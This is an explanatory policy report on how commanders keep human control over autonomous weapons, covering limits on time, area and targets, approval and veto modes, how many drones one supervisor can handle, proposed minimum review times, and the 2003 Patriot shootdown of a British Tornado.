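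Limiting the number of attacks caps the total damage if the weapon misidentifies targets. A munition with a single warhead can attack only once, but a swarm of twenty needs an explicit limit. The cap does not make any individual attack more likely to be correct. Software that mistakes one water tanker for a launcher will probably make the same mistake with the next. A compulsory pause after the first attack, while analysts check what the weapon hit, may therefore protect more people than the cap.

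Commanders can also restrict use to conditions like those in which the weapon was tested, such as daylight, dry ground and little clutter. This restriction lowers the risk of misrecognition, but it fails when the weather changes, and fails more often when an enemy tries to defeat it, for instance with decoys. Boulanin and colleagues therefore ask how predictable, observable and controllable an environment is, and how far an adversary can interfere with it.

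The most direct way to protect civilians is to use the weapon where there are none, or to keep them out while it operates. At sea and in the air, forces declare exclusion zones and warn civilian ships and aircraft by radio. On land, they can put up fences and signs or broadcast warnings. Such measures have long been used with landmines, but Boulanin and colleagues note that fences and warning signs proved ineffective at reducing the danger to civilians. A 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. Some civilians will miss a warning or have nowhere else to go, and they keep their legal protection if they stay.

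At a June 2019 meeting in Stockholm for the SIPRI and ICRC project, experts worked through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, varying the weapon, the target and the surroundings. They found no combination of measures that suited every case. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that most situations will require a combination of controls on the weapon, controls on the environment and human supervision. This conclusion rests on expert judgement rather than measurement. The reasoning is sound, but combining limits helps only if they fail for different reasons. For example, jamming can disable a boundary that relies on satellite navigation and cut the supervisor's radio link at the same time, but an onboard timer and a narrow target profile would still work.

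In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues wrote that every existing autonomous weapon operated within strictly defined parameters and under some form of human supervision. That is harder to assume now, because there are contested accounts of the Russian V2U attacking without a radio link.

### The orders that carry the limits

The people who launch weapons receive their limits through several kinds of order, most of them older than AI. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, note that these internal mechanisms vary in strength and sophistication from state to state. States harmonise them only where doing so brings a military advantage, as it can within an alliance. Two forces on the same front may therefore set different limits on the same type of drone.

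Rules of engagement are the broadest of these limits. The Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* recommends them for AI because armed forces already use them to turn political aims and legal requirements into instructions for an operation. A rule might forbid autonomous attacks on vehicles in towns, or allow only one headquarters to authorize them.

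Air-defence units also work under control orders, which a commander can change by radio from one minute to the next:

| Order | What the crew may fire at | May it fire at an unidentified aircraft? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a specific order | Only under those exceptions |
| Weapons tight | Aircraft positively identified as hostile | No |
| Weapons free | Aircraft not positively identified as friendly | Yes |

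The orders differ mainly in how they treat unknown aircraft, and every autonomous weapon needs an equivalent setting for objects its software cannot classify. Where civilians may be present, only "weapons tight", of the two permissive settings, fits easily with the duty to presume civilian status in case of doubt. If a drone launched under "weapons free" loses its link, it cannot receive a later change to "weapons hold", so the original permission should carry an expiry time.

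Commanders designate fire-control areas largely to keep their own units from hitting one another. In a free-fire area, units may fire without further coordination with the headquarters that established it. In a no-fire area, they need the establishing headquarters' approval, apart from exceptions such as self-defence. In a restrictive fire area, they must follow specific conditions, such as a ban on certain munitions. A free-fire area removes a requirement to coordinate but does not certify that civilians have left, so a planner would be wrong to treat its boundaries as a zone where an autonomous weapon may attack anything that matches its target profile.

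No-strike lists name places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. Engineers can program the coordinates into a weapon. A list covers only the places somebody has recorded, so it would omit a clinic that opened last week. The weapon or its crew must also have the list during the mission. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but according to the American commander in Afghanistan, the crew had taken off without the list.

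Delegated authority determines which officer may grant all these permissions. For conventional strikes, a force can tie an officer's authority to the harm expected from one attack. An officer approving the use of an autonomous weapon approves a period of time and an area, so the delegation also has to limit the length of the period and the size of the area. It should cover extensions too. Otherwise, an officer who may approve one hour could approve six one-hour periods in a row without a more senior officer considering the whole period.

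### Putting AI into rules of engagement

In November 2024, legal, military and technical experts met at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, to try drafting such rules for military AI. The institute's *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives* (Kwik, Zwanenburg, Took and Aarts, 2025) reports the results. Working on a fictional case, the participants considered whether traditional numbered rules can convey instructions specific to AI, and how the authorities that issue them would turn technical detail into guidance that troops can act on.

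A headquarters picks numbered rules of engagement from a catalogue, such as permission to attack a certain class of target, and fills in the particulars. Experts at a workshop on military AI agreed that these rules remain fundamental, but thought that AI's complexity and unpredictability may call for flexible directives written for a particular system and setting. In their brief, they advise drafters to choose deliberately among the kinds of military order instead of using one kind for everything. *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* (2025), the Asser Institute's summary of the workshop, also recommends comprehensive risk assessment, clear instructions and continuing training for operators.

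A catalogue entry such as "Attacks on rocket launchers are permitted in area X" might be inadequate for a weapon with recognition software. A gun crew can follow it because they know what to do if fog comes down. For the weapon, somebody must also specify the recognition score at which it may attack, the visibility it needs, the software version that testers approved, and what it should do with an object half hidden under a tree. A software update can make these instructions obsolete overnight, whereas changing the rules of engagement may need political approval.

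Boddens Hosang, a senior lawyer at the Dutch Ministry of Defence writing in a personal capacity, argues by contrast that classic rules of engagement can cope with autonomous weapons, though they may eventually have to shift from rules oriented to the operator towards rules for specific weapons. Both sides expect instructions tailored to the weapon and differ mostly over which document should contain them. A sensible division would put politically significant limits in the rules of engagement, above all the permitted targets and the treatment of populated areas. Confidence scores, weather limits and software versions could go in directives that a lower headquarters can revise quickly. These directives should be able to tighten the rules but never loosen them.

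Drafting exercises do not test whether tired officers read such directives correctly under pressure, and nobody has published a trial showing that they do. A directive with fifteen conditions could easily work less well in practice than one with four.

### Devitt's advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems. She models it on the advance care directives that patients have been able to draw up since the 1970s, which state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would deliberate without time pressure, with expert advice, and authorise a set of actions that the system may take later, when events move too fast for a person to follow or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive.

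Preparation would rely heavily on simulation. Developers would slow down the simulation of a fast system, such as an automatic defence against cyberattacks, so that the commander could examine each decision and the probabilities behind it. They would speed up the simulation of a slow one, such as a submarine drone on a voyage of several weeks, so that its rare decisions came often enough to hold a person's interest. For swarms, commanders would study how the group behaves across many simulated runs before setting its limits.

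The directive would count as a real act of command only if the commander decides freely, knows the relevant facts and is competent for the task, which includes reasoning about probabilities and complex hypothetical situations. A commander whose staff withheld unfavourable test results has not truly authorised what follows, just as a patient's directive loses validity if doctors gave misleading information. Devitt also wants directives to cover inaction. Her example is whether an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission should reveal its position to help civilians it finds stranded at sea.

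Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have a poor record in medicine. They have shown some use, for instance with dementia patients, but she cites extensive evidence that they do not improve the outcomes that matter. Illness takes unexpected turns, and patients rarely discuss their wishes in enough depth to cover them. She responds that patients may change their minds, whereas a machine will keep to the actions it is authorised to take, and that planners can restrict it to a small set of functions.

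That reply is only partly convincing. Medical directives fall short largely because circumstances change, and a machine's inflexibility is then a disadvantage. A doctor or relative can see that a directive written for one illness makes no sense in another. Nobody can make that judgment for the loitering munition unless someone supervises it. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such an agreement, and mentions that they may behave in ways nobody planned. Her proposal is strongest as a standard for preparation, because an investigator can ask specifically whether the commander had seen the system run in comparable situations and been told how it fails. She does not specify what a directive must contain or what legal form it should take.

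### One order, two windows

Suppose a brigade is looking for truck-mounted rocket launchers and has a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Jamming makes the radio link unreliable, so the staff assume that nobody can intervene after launch. A surveillance aircraft looks over the area at 05:30, and the brigade commander considers this order:

- *Target:* truck-mounted rocket launchers only; no attack on unclassified objects.
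- *Area:* a box three kilometres square in a dry, uninhabited valley.
- *Time:* 06:00 to 07:00.
- *Attacks:* one munition, one attack.
- *Conditions:* daylight and clear visibility.
- *Civilians:* no launch if the last surveillance flight saw any in the box.
- *On expiry:* fly to a marked empty point, land and disarm.

Suppose a staff officer proposes a second version, with a time window from 06:00 to 12:00 and an area that includes a stretch of main road. The only other change is that the rule on civilians now applies only to people on foot and in buildings, because the road always has traffic.

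Some invented figures show how far apart the two orders are. Civilian trucks cross the valley about once in 50 hours, and 20 an hour use the road. The software wrongly classes 2 percent of harmless trucks as launchers. The expected number of such mistakes is

trucks per hour × hours × error rate

For the valley this comes to 0.02 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or one mistake in 2,500 such missions. For the road it is 20 × 6 × 0.02 = 2.4. The chance that the software misclassifies at least one of the 120 trucks is 1 − 0.98¹²⁰, about 91 percent. Unless a real launcher came along early, the munition would most likely hit a civilian truck. (The sum treats every truck as a separate chance of error, which overstates the risk if the same few trucks go back and forth.)

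Moving the box reduces the risk much more here than shortening the window does. One hour over the road still carries a 33 percent chance of a mistake, while six hours over the valley carry a chance of about 1 in 400. This is because the road has about a thousand times as much traffic as the valley, and the longer window is only six times the length of the shorter one.

The level of approval should depend on these differences. If the rules of engagement allow a brigade commander to approve autonomous attacks for up to two hours where staff expect no civilians, the valley order falls within that authority. The road order exceeds both limits, so it goes to a higher commander with legal advice and an estimate of collateral damage. That commander ought to refuse it as written, and could ask for a box that stops well short of the road or for a weapon whose operator confirms the target.

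The orders also differ in how long the commander's information stays good. Assume that the staff consider the surveillance picture stale once there is more than a 5 percent chance that a civilian truck has entered the box since the last look. If trucks arrive at random at an average of r per hour, the chance of at least one arrival within t hours is 1 − e^(−rt), which reaches 5 percent when

t = −ln(0.95) ÷ r ≈ 0.051 ÷ r

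That takes nine seconds on the road but a little over two and a half hours in the valley, so the 05:30 picture is good there until about 08:00.

| | Valley, one hour | Road, six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian trucks expected in the window | 0.02 | 120 |
| Chance of at least one misclassified truck | About 1 in 2,500 | About 91 percent |
| Approval | Brigade commander | Higher commander |
| Picture from 05:30 goes stale | About 08:00, an hour after the window closes | Nine seconds later, half an hour before launch |

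The commander of the road mission therefore never knows who is in the box and has only a forecast of normal traffic. If shelling in the next town drives families onto the road at nine o'clock, the forecast becomes useless with three hours of the window left. If the rules allow repeated approvals, the brigade in the valley could cover a whole morning by sending a new surveillance flight before each one-hour window, but hourly flights over the road would achieve very little.

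### Is a decision at activation enough?

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that the limits a commander sets in advance on area, target category and time can have more effect than a last-minute intervention. Commanders can consult lawyers and technical experts while they plan, whereas operators often have to decide at machine speed or after hours of monotony. Commanders do not need to write code, but they do need a thorough understanding of how the system can fail. The essay concedes that they rarely know in full how a system will perform or how the environment may change.

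A supporter could add that people have always lost control of weapons after release. A cruise missile may fly for an hour before it strikes, but its user chose a particular building, and only the circumstances around it can change during the flight. With the loitering munition, the target itself is also undecided at release. Mines are a closer comparison, since the person who lays one makes a single decision and the victim comes along later, sometimes after the war has ended.

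The legal argument partly depends on when an attack begins. On one view, it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from that moment the weapon directly endangers everything in the area that fits its profile, whether or not its sensors have detected it. On their view, the commander's decision to activate the weapon is the decision to attack, which seems to favour the claim that this decision is sufficient. Their view also means that the attack and the duty to cancel it if circumstances change both continue throughout the window. A commander who cannot cancel the attack therefore needs good grounds at 06:00 for believing that no reason to cancel will arise before 07:00.

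Some experts at the Stockholm workshop thought that a sufficiently sophisticated weapon might need less control by its user during an attack. Others held that the law requires people to make value judgements about a specific situation, whatever the machine can do. Both groups accepted that users should at least control the weapon's parameters, its environment and the interaction between people and machine. Boulanin and colleagues think that human supervision is needed in all but the most static and predictable settings.

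The valley order comes close to such a setting. The target is military by nature, the information stays valid for longer than the window, and almost nobody else is there to be hit by mistake. Even in the valley, though, one objection is that if the crew of a real launcher climb down and raise a white flag, the munition will not respond to their surrender, and the commander, who could have spared them, will not know. Someone who thinks this unlikely enough can reasonably say that the judgement made at activation was sufficient for the valley. For the road, the same commander would be approving attacks on trucks that nobody has seen yet, based on a traffic forecast, and no wording of the order can make up for the missing information.

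## Approving, vetoing and stopping an attack

The legal scholar McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, infers a minimum level of intervention from people's existing duties under the law of war. Those responsible for an attack must be able to intervene enough to meet these duties, so they need sufficient information about the attack and sufficient ability to change what the weapon does. McFarland treats this as a matter of managing risk, including the risk of "runaway failure", in which a weapon goes wrong and nobody can intervene.

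An operator needs both information about an attack and the ability to stop it, but may have only one of them. An operator with clear video but a dead radio link can only watch, and one with a working abort button but a frozen picture doesn't know when to press it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI in general in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They also distinguish between taking over when a system fails and noticing when its output is wrong. With weapons, noticing is usually harder, because engine failure in a drone is obvious, but a drone that has mistaken a farmer's truck for a rocket launcher behaves just like one that has found a launcher.

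### Approving each attack

When a system needs approval to attack, the operator typically sees video of the target with a label, a confidence score and perhaps a map of protected sites nearby. The operator checks what the object is, who is near it and whether the orders allow the attack, then approves or refuses. If the operator misses the message or the screen crashes, the system does not attack. This spares the people around the target but may endanger anyone the target is about to attack. Requiring approval suits attacks that carry a high risk to civilians and can wait a few minutes, such as one on a truck at the edge of a town.

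An approval to attack should expire after a set time, because circumstances can change after the officer gives it. An officer who approves an attack on a truck while it is on an empty road has not considered the market where it parks five minutes later. The approval should also end immediately if the system loses track of the truck. Each approval should cover only one identified object. If an officer approves an attack on "the trucks in this column", the software has to decide which trucks belong to the column.

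### Vetoing within a time window

With a veto, the system notifies the operator that it is about to attack, usually with a countdown, and goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested this in a simulation in which each participant supervised four drones attacking air defences. In the most automated of four versions, the software armed and fired the weapons by itself once the drone was at the right target at the right time. Thirty seconds before each action, a box appeared on the screen, yellow for arming and red for firing, that let the participant veto it.

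Under a veto, the weapon attacks unless the operator objects, even if the operator failed to object because of a phone call or a faulty monitor. A veto therefore suits targets that are military by nature, that threaten someone within seconds or minutes, and that have few civilians around them. Designers can reduce the danger by adapting a railway safeguard, in which a train brakes if the driver stops responding to a periodic signal. A weapon could similarly attack under a veto only while the operator keeps confirming that they are paying attention, and otherwise ask for approval before attacking.

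### Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot

Air-defence crews have used both arrangements for decades, often on the same equipment. Aegis is the combat system of American destroyers and cruisers. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence, and Patriot is a land-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles.

| System | Set to wait for the crew | Set to automatic |
|---|---|---|
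| Aegis | The software prepares the engagement and the crew orders the launch | The system launches at any track that matches rules the crew has activated |
| Phalanx | The system recommends firing and the operator presses the button | The gun fires at objects that meet its criteria, unless the operator orders it to hold fire |
| Patriot | The operator starts each engagement | The system starts engagements itself, unless the operator stops them |

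According to NAVSEA, the US Navy command that develops and maintains its ships and their combat systems, Aegis goes from detecting a threat to engaging it in seconds. Radar detects the threat, computers merge data from several sensors into one track, operators select a weapon, and software calculates when and where to intercept. Aegis automates critical tasks where speed is essential. The crew controls this automation through "doctrine statements", which set the parameters for the computer programs in a given tactical situation. A crew might, for example, single out fast, low-flying objects heading for the ship. The crew therefore makes much of the decision when it writes and activates these statements, before any missile appears.

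A ship set to engage automatically may still need its crew to act before it can fire. In the state described by an older US Navy training slide, FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, the commander may allow automatic tracking and engagement, but the sailors on watch must still take a few steps first. These steps help prevent accidents in peacetime, but they can mislead a crew that loses track of which ones remain. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, a 2003 order to return Patriot launchers to "ready" was intended only as preparation but triggered an automatic engagement. A display should therefore show both the current mode and what the next order will set off.

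An automatic response need not be lethal. The US Navy training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes the Ship Self-Defense System, which links a ship's sensors and weapons and can recommend an engagement to the operators. In automatic mode, the system can fire weapons, jam the attacker's electronics, launch decoys, or combine these. A commander setting risk thresholds could reasonably permit decoys and jamming well before guns, because a decoy launched in response to a harmless airliner is unlikely to kill anyone.

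### Overriding, aborting and switching off

An override changes what a system is doing. The operator might mark a track as friendly, redirect a drone or abort an attack that has already begun. American air defence has two orders for stopping an attack. After "cease fire", the crew stops firing at the target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire", the emergency order, also requires the crew to destroy missiles in flight if it can. An operator who has just recognised that the target is an airliner needs "hold fire", because after "cease fire" a missile already in flight could still hit the aircraft.

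Operators of some loitering munitions have a similar power. The makers of the American Switchblade and the Israeli Harop advertise that operators can call off an attack and send the munition back to circling. The operator watches video from the munition's nose, and the dive continues unless the operator aborts it, for example because a child has walked into view. This suits attacks where the target is well identified but people may come and go, provided the radio link holds. The last moment to abort is earlier than it appears on the video. If a munition dives at 50 metres per second, and the operator's reaction and the radio delay together take two seconds, it will fly another 100 metres before it starts to turn.

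Deactivation ends the system's activity, and suits a system that behaves unpredictably or has attacked something it should not have. The operator may see repeated misclassifications, a weapon outside its area or a warning that a sensor has failed. Shutting down a ship's defences during an attack could lead to the loss of the ship, so crews need a way to disable the weapons while keeping the radar on. It makes sense to let any trained operator stop a system but to require a more senior officer to restart it, because an unnecessary stop wastes time in most operations, while a premature restart can repeat the error that prompted the stop.

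### When jamming cuts the link

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory list situations in which people cannot realistically supervise a system in real time. Enemy action may block communications, the system may have to respond too fast, there may be more systems than people can supervise, or the information may be too complex. They conclude that prior or indirect control may be the only feasible option in such cases.

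The war in Ukraine has made the loss of communications a routine problem. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by live video, which often breaks up near the target because of jamming and because the drone descends out of its controller's line of sight. By 2025 both sides were using drones with terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works and software then steers the drone alone for the last part of the flight, typically a few hundred metres.

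If the link fails after the pilot has marked a target, the drone is closer to a homing missile than to a weapon that finds its own targets, because a person has still made the choice. But the pilot can no longer veto the attack. For a drone with 500 metres left to fly at 25 metres per second, that period lasts 20 seconds, which is shorter than the flight of many artillery shells, and nobody can recall those either. The bigger worry is that the software may lose the marked vehicle behind a tree and fix on another one. A cautious design would break off the attack if it lost the vehicle. If the link fails before the pilot has marked a target, the drone should not attack.

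The Russian V2U is much more autonomous if Ukrainian intelligence is right that it can select its own targets without a link. Moving from one kind of drone to the other may require little new hardware, since both use a camera and an onboard processor. This is one reason outsiders find it hard to tell them apart. Neither side publishes how often its drones attack without a link.

A pilot can sometimes keep control of a drone despite jamming. Since 2024 both armies have also flown drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. The pilot still sees the video feed and can steer away until the last moment. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, so it will not suit every mission. But a commander who plans to attack near civilians under heavy jamming could require it, and keep drones with terminal guidance for places where twenty seconds without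 supervision matter less.

### Slowing the tempo

Commanders can slow a system by limiting attacks per hour, requiring a pause between them, or keeping drones in a holding pattern until staff are ready. The operator works through a queue of proposals in order of urgency. If nobody reviews a proposal, it should wait or expire. Slowing the system is suitable when errors are increasing or conditions have changed, and most targets will still be there in an hour.

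The limit on how many targets the software can propose each hour should depend on how long a proper review takes. Without a limit, people check each target less thoroughly as the software proposes more. Suppose three analysts each need ten minutes to review a target, so together they can review 18 an hour. If the software proposes 60 an hour and the commander wants all of them reviewed, the analysts have only three minutes for each. A cap of 18 preserves the ten minutes, but the other 42 proposals have to wait, and some of those targets get away.

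Planning a slower pace in advance is better than leaving a busy operator to arrange it. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, participants could request a later time for an attack. A request made 15 minutes before the deadline was almost certain to be approved, but the chance fell to zero as the deadline arrived. To spread out the work, one version of the software also highlighted periods in which several drones would need attention at once and suggested which attack to move. Participants using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and longer queues formed.

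### Review by a second operator

In dual review, two people assess the same proposed target, and the weapon fires only if both approve. If either does not answer, there is no attack, and if they disagree, the decision goes to a more senior officer. Dual review suits attacks in populated areas, or on people whose identity is uncertain, when there is time for a second opinion, but it is of little use to a crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile.

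A second check adds little if it repeats the first one's errors, so the second reviewer should record a judgement before seeing the first reviewer's, and preferably look at different evidence, such as an earlier image. Dual review also blocks more lawful attacks. If two independent reviewers each wrongly refuse 5 percent of them, together they will block almost 10 percent. That increase is worth accepting when the attack would be over a town, but perhaps not when the target is shelling a town.

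### How many seconds a missile leaves

All these measures depend on how much time remains for people after the machines have taken theirs. For a defence against incoming missiles, a simple budget is

time for people = (detection distance ÷ missile speed) − processing time − interception time − abort delay

Suppose a ship detects a missile 24 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound. The distance is plausible for a missile skimming the waves, because the curvature of the earth would hide it from a radar about 20 metres above the water until then. The missile will arrive in 80 seconds. The system takes 10 seconds to establish a track and classify it, and the interceptor needs 30 seconds to fly out and hit the missile at a safe distance. That leaves people 40 seconds to decide, during which the missile closes from 21 to 9 kilometres.

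If five such missiles arrive together and one officer reviews them in turn, the officer has 8 seconds for each. If they arrive ten seconds apart, the last review can finish 40 seconds later, so the officer has 80 seconds in all, or 16 for each missile. An attacker can therefore halve the officer's time for each missile by timing the launches so that all five arrive together.

When the crew must approve each launch, no abort delay has to be subtracted from its decision time. A veto, however, has to reach the launcher before it fires. If that takes 2 seconds, the crew has 38 of the 40 seconds left, or 7.6 for each of five missiles. A crew that can destroy its own interceptors in flight can also launch at the last safe moment and keep checking. If the interceptor flies for 20 seconds and an abort takes 2, the crew gains up to 18 seconds, but it risks wasting an expensive interceptor or failing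 to destroy it in time.

Speed uses up the budget quickly:

| Missile speed | Warning from 24 km | Left for people |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 80 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 500 m/s | 48 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 600 m/s | 40 seconds | None |
| 900 m/s | About 27 seconds | None; the defence is already 13 seconds short |

If the incoming missile is faster than 600 metres per second, the crew cannot defend the ship while approving each launch individually, unless it detects the missile earlier, for example with an aircraft's radar, or uses a faster interceptor. Otherwise it has to decide beforehand when to switch to automatic mode. The threshold for switching might be a warning of attack and a check that no friendly or civilian aircraft is nearby. There is more time to decide whether to attack the truck at the edge of town, because nothing forces a decision within 40 seconds unless the truck's crew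 is about to fire.

### How many systems one person can supervise

The usual formula for supervision capacity, known as "fan-out", is

number of systems = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a system can run acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to deal with it. If a drone can search for ten minutes on its own and each target it proposes takes two minutes to review, the formula gives 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 drones.

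That ideal limit assumes that the supervisor works without a break and attends to every drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the example, each drone takes up two of every twelve minutes, so six drones occupy all of the supervisor's time and four occupy 67 percent.

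Cummings and Mitchell also correct the formula for waiting:

number of systems = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is dealing with another drone or has not noticed that it needs attention. If drones in the example wait two minutes on average, the limit falls from 6 to 3.5 (10 ÷ 4 + 1), which in practice means three.

The experiment had twelve participants, three for each version of the software, most of them officers or military trainees. Accounting for waiting time cut the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the version. Even the version with the 30-second veto, which should have reduced the work most, lost 36 percent. Most of the waiting, 63 percent when there was less replanning and 72 percent when there was more, came from people not noticing that a drone needed their attention. With only three people per version,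 the exact percentages mean little. The finding that unnoticed problems caused more delay than queues is more useful, because it suggests that a supervisor who looks idle may still be missing something. The experiment did not measure whether participants vetoed the right attacks.

For attack decisions, the longest wait for a review matters more than the average wait. If three drones propose targets to one supervisor at the same moment and each review takes two minutes, the third proposal waits four minutes. This only delays the attack if the supervisor has to approve it first. But if attacks go ahead unless the supervisor vetoes them within 30 seconds, the second and third will proceed before anyone has looked at them. A force that switches from approval to veto therefore has to assign fewer drones to each supervisor or stagger their proposals, even if the average workload stays the same.

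The number of drones one pilot can handle depends on how long each task takes. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for drone fleets, found that each drone needed its pilot's attention about every 263 seconds on average. Taking manual control after a collision warning or the loss of satellite navigation took about 38 seconds, including 5 to understand the situation. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could handle about seven drones. The study tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15. A dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), argues that older "fan-out" models, which estimate how many robots one person can control, are too optimistic. This is partly because neglect time, the time a robot can be left unattended, combines what the robot can do with how the human behaves.

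Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) give a far larger number, concluding in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They studied an exercise that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held at a US Army urban training site in November 2021. One commander at a time, wearing a virtual-reality headset, directed swarms of up to 183 real air and ground vehicles, plus up to 100 simulated ones. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from sensor readings of signs such as heart rate and speech. It classified 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours.

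The result, though impressive, is limited evidence about supervising attacks. Both commanders had helped develop the system. The sensors could not measure visual workload, probably a major part of the job, so Adams and colleagues estimated it using a model of one person supervising one aircraft. Printed codes that were easy for the vehicles' cameras to read represented enemies and civilians, so nobody had to decide whether an object was a launcher or a load of pipes. Adams told Oregon State University that the commanders selected a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, rather than driving individual vehicles.

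The commanders struggled when they had to attend to vehicles one by one. One felt "red lined" when told to pick only simulated drones out of a mixed group, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew standing near the real ones. Picking out individual drones is much closer to approving individual attacks than launching a play is. At another point, position reports lagged by half a minute or more while the team kept issuing orders. "We were flying blind," the same commander said. A supervisor with such delayed reports cannot effectively veto an attack, since the drone may have reached a different street by the time its position appears on the screen.

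A second supervisor doesn't necessarily double capacity. When the two commanders split the area between them for one shift, one reported a lower workload. The other reported a higher one, because of the extra talk and the need to work out who had caused what near the boundary. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the same DARPA programme, which divided the work by role. A swarm commander set objectives and adjusted the plan, while a swarm operator turned the plan into orders to the vehicles. This division helps in an attack because the person judging whether a target fits the mission isn't also directing the vehicles.

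Sudden changes in the number of drones can also make an operator's job harder. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people recruited online seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones, one of which vanished, and asked what colour it was. Participants tended to report a higher workload after a small reduction in the swarm than when the number had stayed the same. Jumps of eight or more drones made them less accurate. The task was simple and the participants were not soldiers, but the result is a reason to leave supervisors some spare capacity. A supervisor who can just manage twelve drones may not cope if a colleague's eight are added without warning. Hunt and colleagues also consider a universal limit impractical, because capacity varies with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

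### Should the law set a minimum review time?

In April 2026, ARI proposed that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. The aim is to make full autonomy an exception that somebody has to justify.

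ARI bases its deliberately low minimum of five seconds on research into how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. It argues that people cannot form even a minimal understanding in less than about three seconds, and that the benefit of extra time levels off after about seven. But ARI also maintains that with ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot shootdowns, an operator cannot process and override a recommendation, which makes the difference between automatic and manual modes meaningless. Both claims can be true only if five seconds is enough for some awareness but not for a real decision. ARI comes close to conceding this by calling the delay a precondition for meaningful oversight, not a guarantee of it.

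The obvious objection is that delay gets people killed when defence must be fast. The missile travelling at 500 metres per second leaves the crew 8 seconds, enough for one five-second review. Reviewing two missiles separately would take ten seconds, so the crew would have to break the rule or risk letting one through. At 900 metres per second, the defence is already too slow, and every second of delay makes it worse. ARI's exemption answers this objection for ships and for bases under missile attack, but it leaves unclear what counts as defence. A drone that hunts rocket launchers before they fire also protects people, and a force that dislikes the rule has an incentive to call it defensive.

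The proposed five-second minimum is too weak for slower attacks. In Trabucco's hypothetical, a drone gives its operator fifteen seconds to respond, then fires without an answer. That would satisfy the minimum unless the law also required the operator to approve the attack. Five seconds is also far too short to work out who is in the house beside the truck. A legal minimum may become the time operators normally get, particularly if contractors design their displays around it.

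Setting review times according to risk would avoid some of these problems. A force could require several minutes and explicit approval for attacks near homes, a shorter period for military vehicles in open country, and no review for incoming missiles once a commander has activated automatic defence. It would also have to give each target its own review time. If ten proposals appear together and their five-second windows run in parallel, a single operator has an average of half a second for each.

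## Evidence on whether human checks catch errors

Extra review time helps only if people use it to find mistakes. Evidence on whether they do comes from accident inquiries, experiments and, for one Israeli system, journalists' interviews with intelligence officers. In the best-documented failures, American Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### A Tornado classified as a missile

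Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew queried the track using identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

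The crew's IFF query was a weaker check than it seemed because the Patriot computer already used the lack of a reply, along with the flight profile, to classify tracks as hostile missiles. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

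The crew had few other ways to catch the mistake. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. They had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry found that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms.

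*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew that shot down the jet had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed those rules among the causes of the shootdown.

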